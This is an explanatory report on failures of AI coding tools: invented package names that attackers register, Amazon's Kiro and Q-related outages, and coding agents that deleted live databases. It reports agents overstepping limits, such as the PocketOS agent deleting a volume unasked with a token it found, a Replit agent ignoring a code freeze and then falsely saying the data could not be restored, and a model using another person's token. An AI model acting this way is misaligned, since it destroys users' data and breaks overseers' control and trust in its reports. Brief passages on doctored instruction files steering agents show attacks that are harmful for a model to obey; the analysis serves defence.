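Models can also find errors, which may offset some of the ones they make. At the company whose output doubled, AI reviewers took over much of the checking and reversals did not rise. This is consistent with AI review working but doesn't test it, because no comparable group kept human review for the same increase in changes. AI reviewers also miss things, as Copilot's four comments on the Moonwell update showed. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, later developers had no more trouble maintaining code written with AI help, though other studies they cite found more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) and more rewriting of agents' code.

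There is less evidence on AI-written tests. In principle they should help, since a model can write hundreds of cases that a busy developer would skip. But a model that overlooked a condition in the code may overlook it again in the test, which then passes even though the code is wrong. In the Pillow example, a hundred more tests on the same laptop would all have passed. The number of tests probably matters less than whether they run in a realistic environment and whether someone has written down what the program must do before the model writes the code or the tests.

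In *Balancing AI tensions*, a follow-up to the DORA survey, Baolin and Harvey report that, by engineers' own accounts, the time AI saves on writing code often goes into auditing it.

Newer models should make fewer mistakes, and the failure reports offer one hint that they do. Reports of agents losing track of earlier facts or rules peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell every month to five in January 2026. Reports overall stayed high, with 179 labels in December. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer working memory may explain the fall, but many reports don't name the model version.

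He and colleagues tried to measure how three model releases, the last of them Opus 4.6 in February 2026, affected output. They could not separate the effect from the general rise in AI use, because a made-up release date in August 2025 produced an equally large effect. They did not test the effect on defects. The models that Cotroneo and colleagues compared with people are older than these three, so their higher rate of serious vulnerabilities may no longer hold. Greater skill at coding would help less with an accident like the one on Azure, where the code was fine but the agent never looked at the price.

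Some companies have changed their controls without waiting for better evidence. Spotify merges more than twice as many code changes a month as it did before with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and it has revised its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back faulty releases. A quick rollback shortens the outage when a fragile change reaches production, but it doesn't make the code less fragile.

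## Invented software packages that attackers can register

Coding assistants sometimes give developers a command to install a library that does not exist. The installation usually fails, and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone can publish software under an unused name. If a stranger has since taken the name, the same command installs the stranger's code.

### How an installer finds a package

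A package is a bundle of code published for others to reuse. To add one to a project, a developer lists its name in a file called a manifest, and a program called a package manager downloads it from a registry, a public store of packages (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026, *YUL*). Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. For example, `pip install pillow` fetches the image library Pillow from PyPI, along with any other packages that Pillow needs. Nothing in this process checks that the name belongs to the package the developer wanted, and a package can run its own code during installation.

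People can easily get package names wrong too. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py, but "tabula" is an unrelated text formatter last updated in 2012 (Schipper, 2026, *Slopsquatting*).

A model that doesn't check the registry writes whatever name best fits the patterns in its training data. Real package names follow conventions, so a name that nobody has published can still look right. One model apparently blended two real JavaScript packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". In a Trend Micro paper also called *Slopsquatting*, Park found that models spliced familiar word parts in the same way, especially when asked for new or niche tools.

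### The 2024 measurement

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement. They gave 16 models questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Code alone doesn't always show which packages it needs, so they took names from install commands and also asked each model to list the packages. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' lists of January 2024:

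Rate = (invented package mentions) ÷ (all package mentions) = 440,445 ÷ 2.23 million = 19.7%

The invented mentions contained 205,474 different names. The 19.7% average is a poor guide to any particular model's rate, because 13 of the 16 models were open-source and averaged 21.7%, while the three commercial models averaged 5.2%. The true rates may have been slightly higher, since other people could already have registered some of the invented names.

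Few of the names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, and almost half differed by six or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for the wrong language.

To exploit an invented package name, an attacker needs one that models will produce again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name returned in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, more than once for 58%, and never for 39%. These figures apply only to prompts that had already produced an invented name, but they show that many such names recur consistently. Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one model.

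### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| 2024: open-source average | 21.7% |
| 2024: commercial average | 5.2% |
| 2024: best model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.6% |
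| 2026: GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |
| 2026: DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| 2026: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |

The best newer model was no better than the best one from 2024, although DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, had caught up with commercial models. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented package name.

The comparison over time is approximate. Churilov took names only from the code and install commands. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, partly because they counted correct import names as invented packages when they differed from the package name. The Pillow package, for example, is imported as PIL.

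Small models that people run on their own computers still invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Djire, Olatunji and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 63.1% of the packages it recommended for the programming language Rust.

Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the test but 42% of the mentions of invented names. This helps attackers, because an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same public tutorials and documentation. If so, no single developer can remove the error for everyone.

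### Agents that can look names up

An agent with web access could check a package name before using it. Park tested three coding agents on the ten tasks for which models without such tools had invented the most names. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many as those models. Cursor, which was connected to live search and documentation tools, still invented some names, but the fewest of the three.

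These tasks exaggerate the problem, however, because an AI wrote them and several called for the latest version of a library that could not be found. In one task, Codex listed four such libraries that the request had named. Codex did not invent those names, but it still failed by not objecting to them.

Agents also don't always use the tools they have. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to copy recent projects from GitHub without telling them who owned each project, so the agents had to supply the owners' names themselves. Cursor got 93.4% of the addresses right when it searched the web first, but 99.1% wrong when it didn't. It skipped the search in 32% of runs, so more than a third of all addresses were wrong. These figures don't give a rate for invented packages, because the test used code projects instead, many of them too new for the models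 to know.

Newer agents often check package registries, but not always. In Java tasks set by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 queried the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14. The researchers counted outdated versions, not invented names, so their results don't show how often these agents still invent package names.

### From a wrong name to an attack

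Suppose that on Monday a developer follows a model's advice and tries to install a package that the model invented. The package manager reports an error, so the developer looks for another library. On Tuesday a stranger registers the name and uploads a program that steals passwords. On Wednesday another developer asks a similar question and gets the same advice. This time the installation succeeds, without the error that was the only warning.

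Registering a name requires little more than an email address, Churilov notes, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called the practice of registering AI-invented package names "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to the Czech news report *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* from Root.cz. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering likely misspellings.

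So far, people seem to register few invented names. Within about six months, they had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one package contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders. The list of 104 shared names had become public by mistake, but only one of them was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. With so few registrations, the study could have missed an effect of publication unless it raised the rate roughly tenfold. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

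### Demonstrations and malicious cases

The best-known cases are harmless demonstrations. Security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called "huggingface-cli" after models kept recommending that name instead of the correct one, huggingface_hub. Aikido, a security company, reports that the package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months and that Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

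In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered the package name "react-codeshift" before an attacker could. The name had appeared in AI-written instruction files for agents without anyone planting it. According to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026), it spread to 237 GitHub projects as people copied one another's work. The package was downloaded after Eriksen registered it.

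The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes a related test in which the package name came from published documentation rather than being invented by an agent. Researchers registered an unclaimed name that the documentation already pointed to, and within an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server.

There are fewer malicious cases, and the role of AI in them is harder to establish. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, a campaign of harmful packages that Koi Security exposed in October 2025. The firm linked the campaign to slopsquatting because of the packages' names, but the names don't show how many victims installed the packages on a model's advice.

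A near miss at the software company Softjourn, which Churchill (2026) retells in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, shows the link more directly. A coding agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. Softjourn requires its engineers to check AI-recommended packages by hand, and the engineer checking this one saw that the project was a few days old with almost no downloads and did not use it.

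### Accident or abuse

Al Hasan and Biswas classify invented packages as unintended harm from ordinary use, separate from malicious exploitation. This works as long as nobody has registered the name, since a failed installation is only a small accident. If someone registers the name and uses the package to steal passwords, that is abuse, even though it depended on the model's error. Similarly, some Moonwell users borrowed against a price that was wrong by accident.

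Hoffmann's six mechanisms only partly cover these cases. Inventing the package name is an AI failure, and installing the package unchecked is a failure of human oversight. But the attacker doesn't tamper with the model, so this is not an attack on an AI system in Hoffmann's sense. It would be if the attacker also caused the model to suggest the name, and *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that doctored instruction files can make an agent suggest a package the attacker has chosen. Both cases would look the same to the victim, so investigators have to find out where the name came from.

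An incident report should therefore record both the model's error and the attacker's act. Otherwise, model developers may not learn about an error they could reduce, or nobody may look for the person who registered the name.

### What each defence misses

Developers can train models to invent fewer packages, though this sometimes makes the models much worse at coding. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one DeepSeek model on answers without invented packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell by half.

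The simplest check users can make is to look the name up in the registry. Sharma and colleagues built this check into YUL, a tool that stops an agent from adding packages that aren't in the registry to the manifest. It worked even when they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without checking. But YUL accepts any name that somebody has registered. Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper gave as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI, including the unrelated "tabula".

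Checking a package's age and download count would catch many new malicious packages, as it did at Softjourn. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) proposes automating this check with a program that classifies packages by their metadata. But an attacker can wait until a package is no longer new, and a high download count may only mean that many people followed the same bad advice, which is why "huggingface-cli" would have looked popular after three months.

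An approved list is stricter, because developers can install only packages that somebody has already vetted. Spracklen and colleagues consider it blunt because it needs constant updating. The list also gives no protection if an approved package later becomes malicious. Park describes how attackers released versions of rand-user-agent that gave them hidden access to developers' computers. The package had more than 45,000 weekly downloads.

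| What the agent tries to install | Name lookup | Age and downloads | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name that nobody has registered | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Invented name that a stranger registered last week | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| The same package a year and 30,000 downloads later | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Approved package with a malicious new version | Allows | Allows | Allows |
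| Useful, honest package from last week | Allows | Blocks | Blocks until someone adds it |

Some companies also use tools that compare each package with a database of known malware, but these tools can't recognise a new attack. Others have a cooldown, waiting some days before they accept a new release so that somebody else may discover a problem first. This conflicts with YUL, which requires the latest release because old ones may contain known security flaws.

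Registries can protect all their users by refusing certain names. Root.cz reports that npm rejects names too similar to existing projects, but this does little to stop an attacker from registering an invented name that resembles no real package. PyPI also keeps a list of prohibited names. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, suggests that registries could use their records of failed lookups to spot the names at risk. Blocking the 104 names that all five models invented would have covered 42% of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's test, but would have left the other 2,178 names unblocked.

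## Amazon's outages and the dispute over what caused them

Amazon had several outages between December 2025 and March 2026, some of which followed work its engineers had done with AI tools. No attacker was involved. Amazon and the press agree on more of the facts than a reader of the headlines would expect, and much of their dispute is about what counts as the cause.

### The Kiro incident

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers their AWS spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make some changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

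An environment is the set of servers, databases and network settings on which a service runs. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the event as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation. This is AWS's tool for infrastructure as code, which creates, changes or deletes servers, networks and databases based on files that describe them. Engineers often rebuild test environments this way because doing so clears out old faults and no customers are affected. In production, the service is offline until the rebuild is finished. None of the accounts mentions a loss of customer data, though agents at other companies have caused such losses.

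Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, objects that Cost Explorer failed for the whole China partition, a group of regions that AWS runs separately from the rest. If that is right, customers with all their servers in mainland China lost the service completely.

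The event was still minor. The Financial Times itself says it was nowhere near as severe as the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took ChatGPT and other customers' apps offline. AWS traces that outage to a failure in the system that translates names into network addresses, which cut off a database service that many other services depend on. The two outages lasted almost the same time, so the difference in severity came from their reach and how much customers needed the affected services.

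### How both accounts can be true

On AWS, people and programs act under roles, which are named sets of permissions. Each permission allows certain actions on certain resources, such as restarting one server. AWS checks whether the role allows each command, but this check can't catch a permitted command that is a bad idea. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions as the engineer.

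The Stack quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". An invented example shows what this means for an engineer who needs to repair one faulty setting:

| Command | Role the company expected | Role the engineer had |
|---|---|---|
| Read the service's settings | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change one setting | Allowed | Allowed |
| Restart the service | Allowed | Allowed |
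| Delete the whole environment | Refused | Allowed |

The last command takes the service down if the agent has the broader role, but only returns an error if it has the expected one. The outage therefore required both a bad choice and a role that permitted it. The Financial Times' sources emphasise the choice and Amazon emphasises the role, but neither account rules out the other.

A second person could also have stopped the deletion. According to the Financial Times, Amazon normally requires a second person's approval for such changes, but the engineers did not ask for it.

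Amazon adds that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. So somebody had either changed that setting or approved the deletion, and Amazon has not said which. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company as saying that users must configure which actions Kiro can take. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step. Even with the default setting, the engineer who started the job receives the request and may approve it from habit.

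### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon argued that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool or manual action". This is true, since anybody with permission to delete an environment can do so, but it doesn't show that a person was as likely as Kiro to delete it.

Suppose that engineers with too broad a role delete a live environment in one of every 10,000 repairs, and an agent with the same role does so in one of every 1,000. Handing the repairs to the agent would multiply the risk by ten. Amazon would still be right to narrow the role first, because that would prevent both kinds of deletion. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published error rates for engineers or AI tools.

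Without such rates, the answer depends on what an engineer would plausibly have done. Someone who maintained Cost Explorer would almost certainly know that deleting its production environment would take it offline, and would probably try a smaller repair first. Engineers sometimes delete the wrong thing, often because they think they are working on a test copy. Kiro may also have been following the engineer's request for a rebuild, which is roughly how Quinn reads Amazon's statement. If the Financial Times' sources are right that Kiro itself chose to delete the environment, a person with the same permissions could have caused the outage but probably would not have.

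Amazon has not published its internal review of the outage, which would help settle the dispute. The Stack notes that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public review. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its statement, so that claim relies on accounts from anonymous employees. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Kiro.

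TechTarget also quotes Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, who said that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Middleton's view supports Amazon's diagnosis but makes "user error" a strange name for it. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* reproduces a longer version of the statement, in which the user is an AWS employee. AWS built the agent, employed the user and controlled the role. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is fair, the event was both an accident in the wide sense and the result of negligence.

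TechTarget describes an earlier case, in 2025, in which excess permissions helped an attacker plant malicious instructions in an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's older coding assistant. AWS blamed a GitHub token whose permissions it had set wrongly.

### The disputed second event

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption that involved Amazon Q. Amazon told the newspaper that both events were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In a public statement, it then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire later added a clarification from an AWS spokesperson, who said that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

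### A week of outages in Amazon's shop

Amazon's online shop is a large customer of AWS, but The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, describes the two as largely independent, each with its own processes. A new rule at AWS therefore doesn't automatically apply to the shop.

Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The best-known began on 5 March at about 2 p.m. Eastern time. CNA's *Amazon says it fixed issue that led to website outage for thousands* reports that complaints on the outage tracker Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m. Amazon attributed the outage to a "software code deployment".

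Business Insider obtained internal documents with much larger numbers. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* summarises them:

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong for shoppers | Incorrect delivery times at checkout | Failed checkouts, missing prices and account details |
| Lost orders | About 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Cause given in the documents | Partly Amazon's AI tool Q | A production change made without the formal documentation and approval process |

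Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the 5 March outage, and nothing in these accounts connects that outage with AI. It shows what can happen if somebody can change a critical system without anyone else's approval. The order counts are presumably estimates, and some shoppers may have bought the same things later.

Some coverage conflated the incidents. The headline of Roytburg's article attributes website crashes to advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki, and the text then describes the six-hour outage. The documents link an AI tool only to the smaller incident three days earlier, but a reader of the article could easily conclude that the wiki caused the longer outage.

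Amazon said that only one of that week's incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was probably the incident of 2 March, although Amazon's statement gives no date.

Amazon also says in the statement that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the tool's bad advice. As with the role in December, Amazon seems to use "cause" only for the weakness that let one team's mistake spread so widely. That is useful for deciding what to repair, but the tool also contributed to the incident, because the engineer acted on its advice.

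The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a large reach and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note is mostly compatible with Amazon's account, despite appearing to contradict it. A change that a person makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if the person typed every line. The note also covered several months, while Amazon's count covered one week.

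Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. The reports don't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment. The note also said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established", which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI had nothing to do with the problem.

### How an outdated page becomes confident advice

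Amazon has not published the wiki page or the engineer's question. Tools that answer questions about a company's own systems commonly search its documents and give the best-matching passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An invented case shows how it can go wrong:

1. In 2022, an engineer writes a wiki page about wrong delivery dates. It says to clear a table of warehouse closing times, which the system refills within a minute. At the time, this is correct.
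2. In 2024, another team changes the system so that the table refills only overnight. The team doesn't know about the page, so nobody updates it.
3. In 2026, a new engineer asks the AI tool how to correct the delivery dates for one warehouse. The tool looks for text that resembles the question. The old page matches closely, and its age doesn't count against it.
4. The tool passes one paragraph to the model, without the date at the top of the page or the comment at the bottom that asks whether this still works.
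5. The page says nothing about correcting a single warehouse. The model infers that the same method applies and writes a short, clear answer with a command ready to copy.
6. The engineer runs the command. The table stays empty until night, and the shop shows wrong delivery dates for every warehouse.

A person who opened the page might have noticed the date or the comment, but might also have missed both, since people follow old instructions too. The "user error" account is therefore more plausible here than for the December deletion. But the AI tool made the mistake more likely by not showing the signs that the page was old and by applying its instructions to a case they didn't cover.

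The Wharton business school commentary *Governing AI Agents* attributes Amazon's incident to a basic limit of language models, which in its view predict text without understanding it. That explanation goes further than the evidence supports. A human expert who had only the old page would also have given wrong advice, and a more capable model could not have detected the 2024 change without inspecting the system.

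Wharton's practical suggestion, to make agents cite up-to-date sources, is better founded. In the example, a link and a date beside the answer would have given the engineer a reason to doubt it, but only if they looked. An automatic check could warn the engineer when the page is older than the last change to the system it describes. Trying the command in staging would have revealed the empty table before any shopper saw a wrong date.

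### Pressure to use the tools

The Financial Times reported in February that Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more incidents that needed a rapid response because of the cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages.

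Quinn charges that Amazon cuts staff, urges those who remain to use AI, and then blames them for supervising it badly. This is a structural explanation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since another engineer in the same job would have faced the same pressure. The sequence of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the pressure caused any particular outage. Quinn also says that Amazon's outages were not unusually frequent or severe, and mainly criticises the company's reaction to them.

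Amazon has since changed how it judges engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) presents a revised guideline under which the outcome matters most, rather than the choice of tools. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, Bishop (2026) reports that the guideline puts results for customers above how much engineers use AI. Neither source presents the change as a response to the outages, but it should make it easier for engineers to decide that a task is unsuitable for an agent.

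### What Amazon changed, and what it denies

| Safeguard | Source | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access at AWS | Amazon | Confirmed |
| Staff training at AWS | Financial Times, quoting Amazon | Confirmed |
| Updated internal guidance after the wiki incident | Amazon | Confirmed |
| Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | Financial Times, from a briefing note | Denied |
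| A 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems | NDTV, from Business Insider's report | Its March statement doesn't mention the reset |

Under the reset, two people must review an engineer's work before a change, and the engineer must use an internal tool for documentation and approval. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, called this "controlled friction". In its March statement, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools". If the reset covers every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped, the denial could be literally correct even though engineers who use AI now need more approvals. But the reported rule on senior approval explicitly mentions AI-assisted changes, so the briefing note and the company's statement contradict each other on that rule.

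The reset would help prevent outages like the one on 5 March, which was caused by a change that had skipped the approval process. It would help less against outdated advice, because two reviewers may both rely on the same outdated page.

AWS's peer review can stop an agent's destructive command only if the reviewer sees the command itself. If a colleague only approves an engineer's access in the morning, that review won't stop an agent from deleting the environment in the afternoon. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Developers may also lack time for reviews. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, in which 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before saving it to the project.

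Narrowing an agent's permissions requires no reviewer, because the system blocks the forbidden command every time. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an interview with an AWS product manager, describes permission settings that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. A company could then let an engineer delete an environment but block the same command from an agent working under the engineer's role. The interview also recommends giving agents separate developer accounts, where a deletion can't reach production. Such restrictions would probably have stopped Kiro in December, but they would not have helped in the wiki incident, where a person acted on the AI's advice.

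## Agents that deleted live databases

When Amazon's agent Kiro rebuilt a live environment, customers lost the use of a service but apparently no data. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, lost both service and data on 24 April 2026 because a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder and the hosting company have each published an account. They agree on which command deleted the database but disagree about the permissions and backups involved.

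### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS used the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The founder's side comes from Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post dated Saturday, 25 April:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when a credential didn't match what the system expected.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage on which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a customer's database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
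3. It needed a token to do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent the command `volumeDelete` to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and the backups stored with it disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

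Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people who came to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. Some recent PocketOS customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

Some reports, such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, describe a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then the rental companies were working again from the old backup, which had large gaps. The missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Most of that delay was probably not technical. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration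 took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

### What Railway disputes

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over everything a customer runs. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had a token for its whole account. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

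The two also differ on backups. Crane quoted Railway's own documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Even so, backups that a customer can't see are little help right after a deletion.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends as much on the system that receives the command as on the command itself. When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, so they could change their mind. The API had no such delay. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, that the API call deletes immediately and permanently. Railway has since added the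 48-hour delay to the API.

### Replit's freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes made without permission, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters.

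The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still change the database, and Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze. Replit also used a single database for testing and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the app was a demo, although the deleted data were real.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. If he had believed the agent and started again, the false claim would have done more lasting damage than the deletion. SaaStr describes the claim as an attempt at concealment. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked the proper internal documents. Missing information explains the false claim at least as well as concealment does.

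### A correct command with the wrong target

Terraform is a widely used tool for infrastructure as code, like Amazon's CloudFormation. It compares the files that describe a system with a state file, its record of what it has already created. The command `terraform plan` lists the differences, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the record.

The last command is short and usually names no server or database. Its target depends on which state file Terraform is using, so the same correctly typed words can be harmless or ruinous:

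| State file in use | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing |
| Record of a few unwanted duplicates | The duplicates |
| Record of the live system | The live system |

On the evening of 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* explains that Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud and added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude Code advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

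Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude ran Terraform, the tool had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time.

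Because the old record was in place, the command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic snapshots of the database. It would have been sensible if the record had covered only the duplicates. Two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings became inaccessible. Grigorev bought a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, and restored the database from it after 24 hours. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

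`terraform destroy` could delete the course platform only once the old state file arrived, and nobody checked what the command would now delete. Fortune attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates.

### The model's part in it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates overeager behaviour, where an agent goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what a command will affect. The PocketOS agent was overeager when it used a token it happened to find and deleted something nobody had mentioned. It may also have misjudged which data the volume held. At DataTalks.Club, the mistake about what the command would affect mattered more, because Grigorev had asked for deletions and saw the command announced. The Replit agent acted against a direct order.

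Anthropic had already described the first habit in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. A user asked the model to make a change on GitHub, which it had no access to. Instead of asking the user to log in, the model searched for an access token and used one it had recognized as somebody else's. On another occasion, when one process appeared to be broken, the model shut down every process the user was running on that system.

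The same document also reports that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than the version before it in a set of more than 100 realistic coding situations, some of which involved deleting data volumes. Crane stressed that PocketOS had paid for the best model available. A model that is safer on average can still delete a database, and the better average doesn't help a company that loses its only production database.

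Written rules helped less than PocketOS had hoped. The agent later quoted a rule that banned destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not strictly cover a call to Railway's API, which is not a git command, although any engineer would have understood the intent. In Anthropic's tests, extra instructions to check with the user made the model noticeably safer, so such rules are worth writing, but they don't prevent an agent from breaking them.

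### The change that would have saved the data

For each company, a single change outside the model would probably have been enough:

| Company | Change | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | An outage until somebody reverses the deletion |
| Replit | Separate databases for testing and live use | Loss of test data |
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection on the live database | Loss of servers and network, which Terraform can rebuild |

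A delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS knew within minutes because its whole business had stopped, but a company might not notice that an old archive was gone until the third day.

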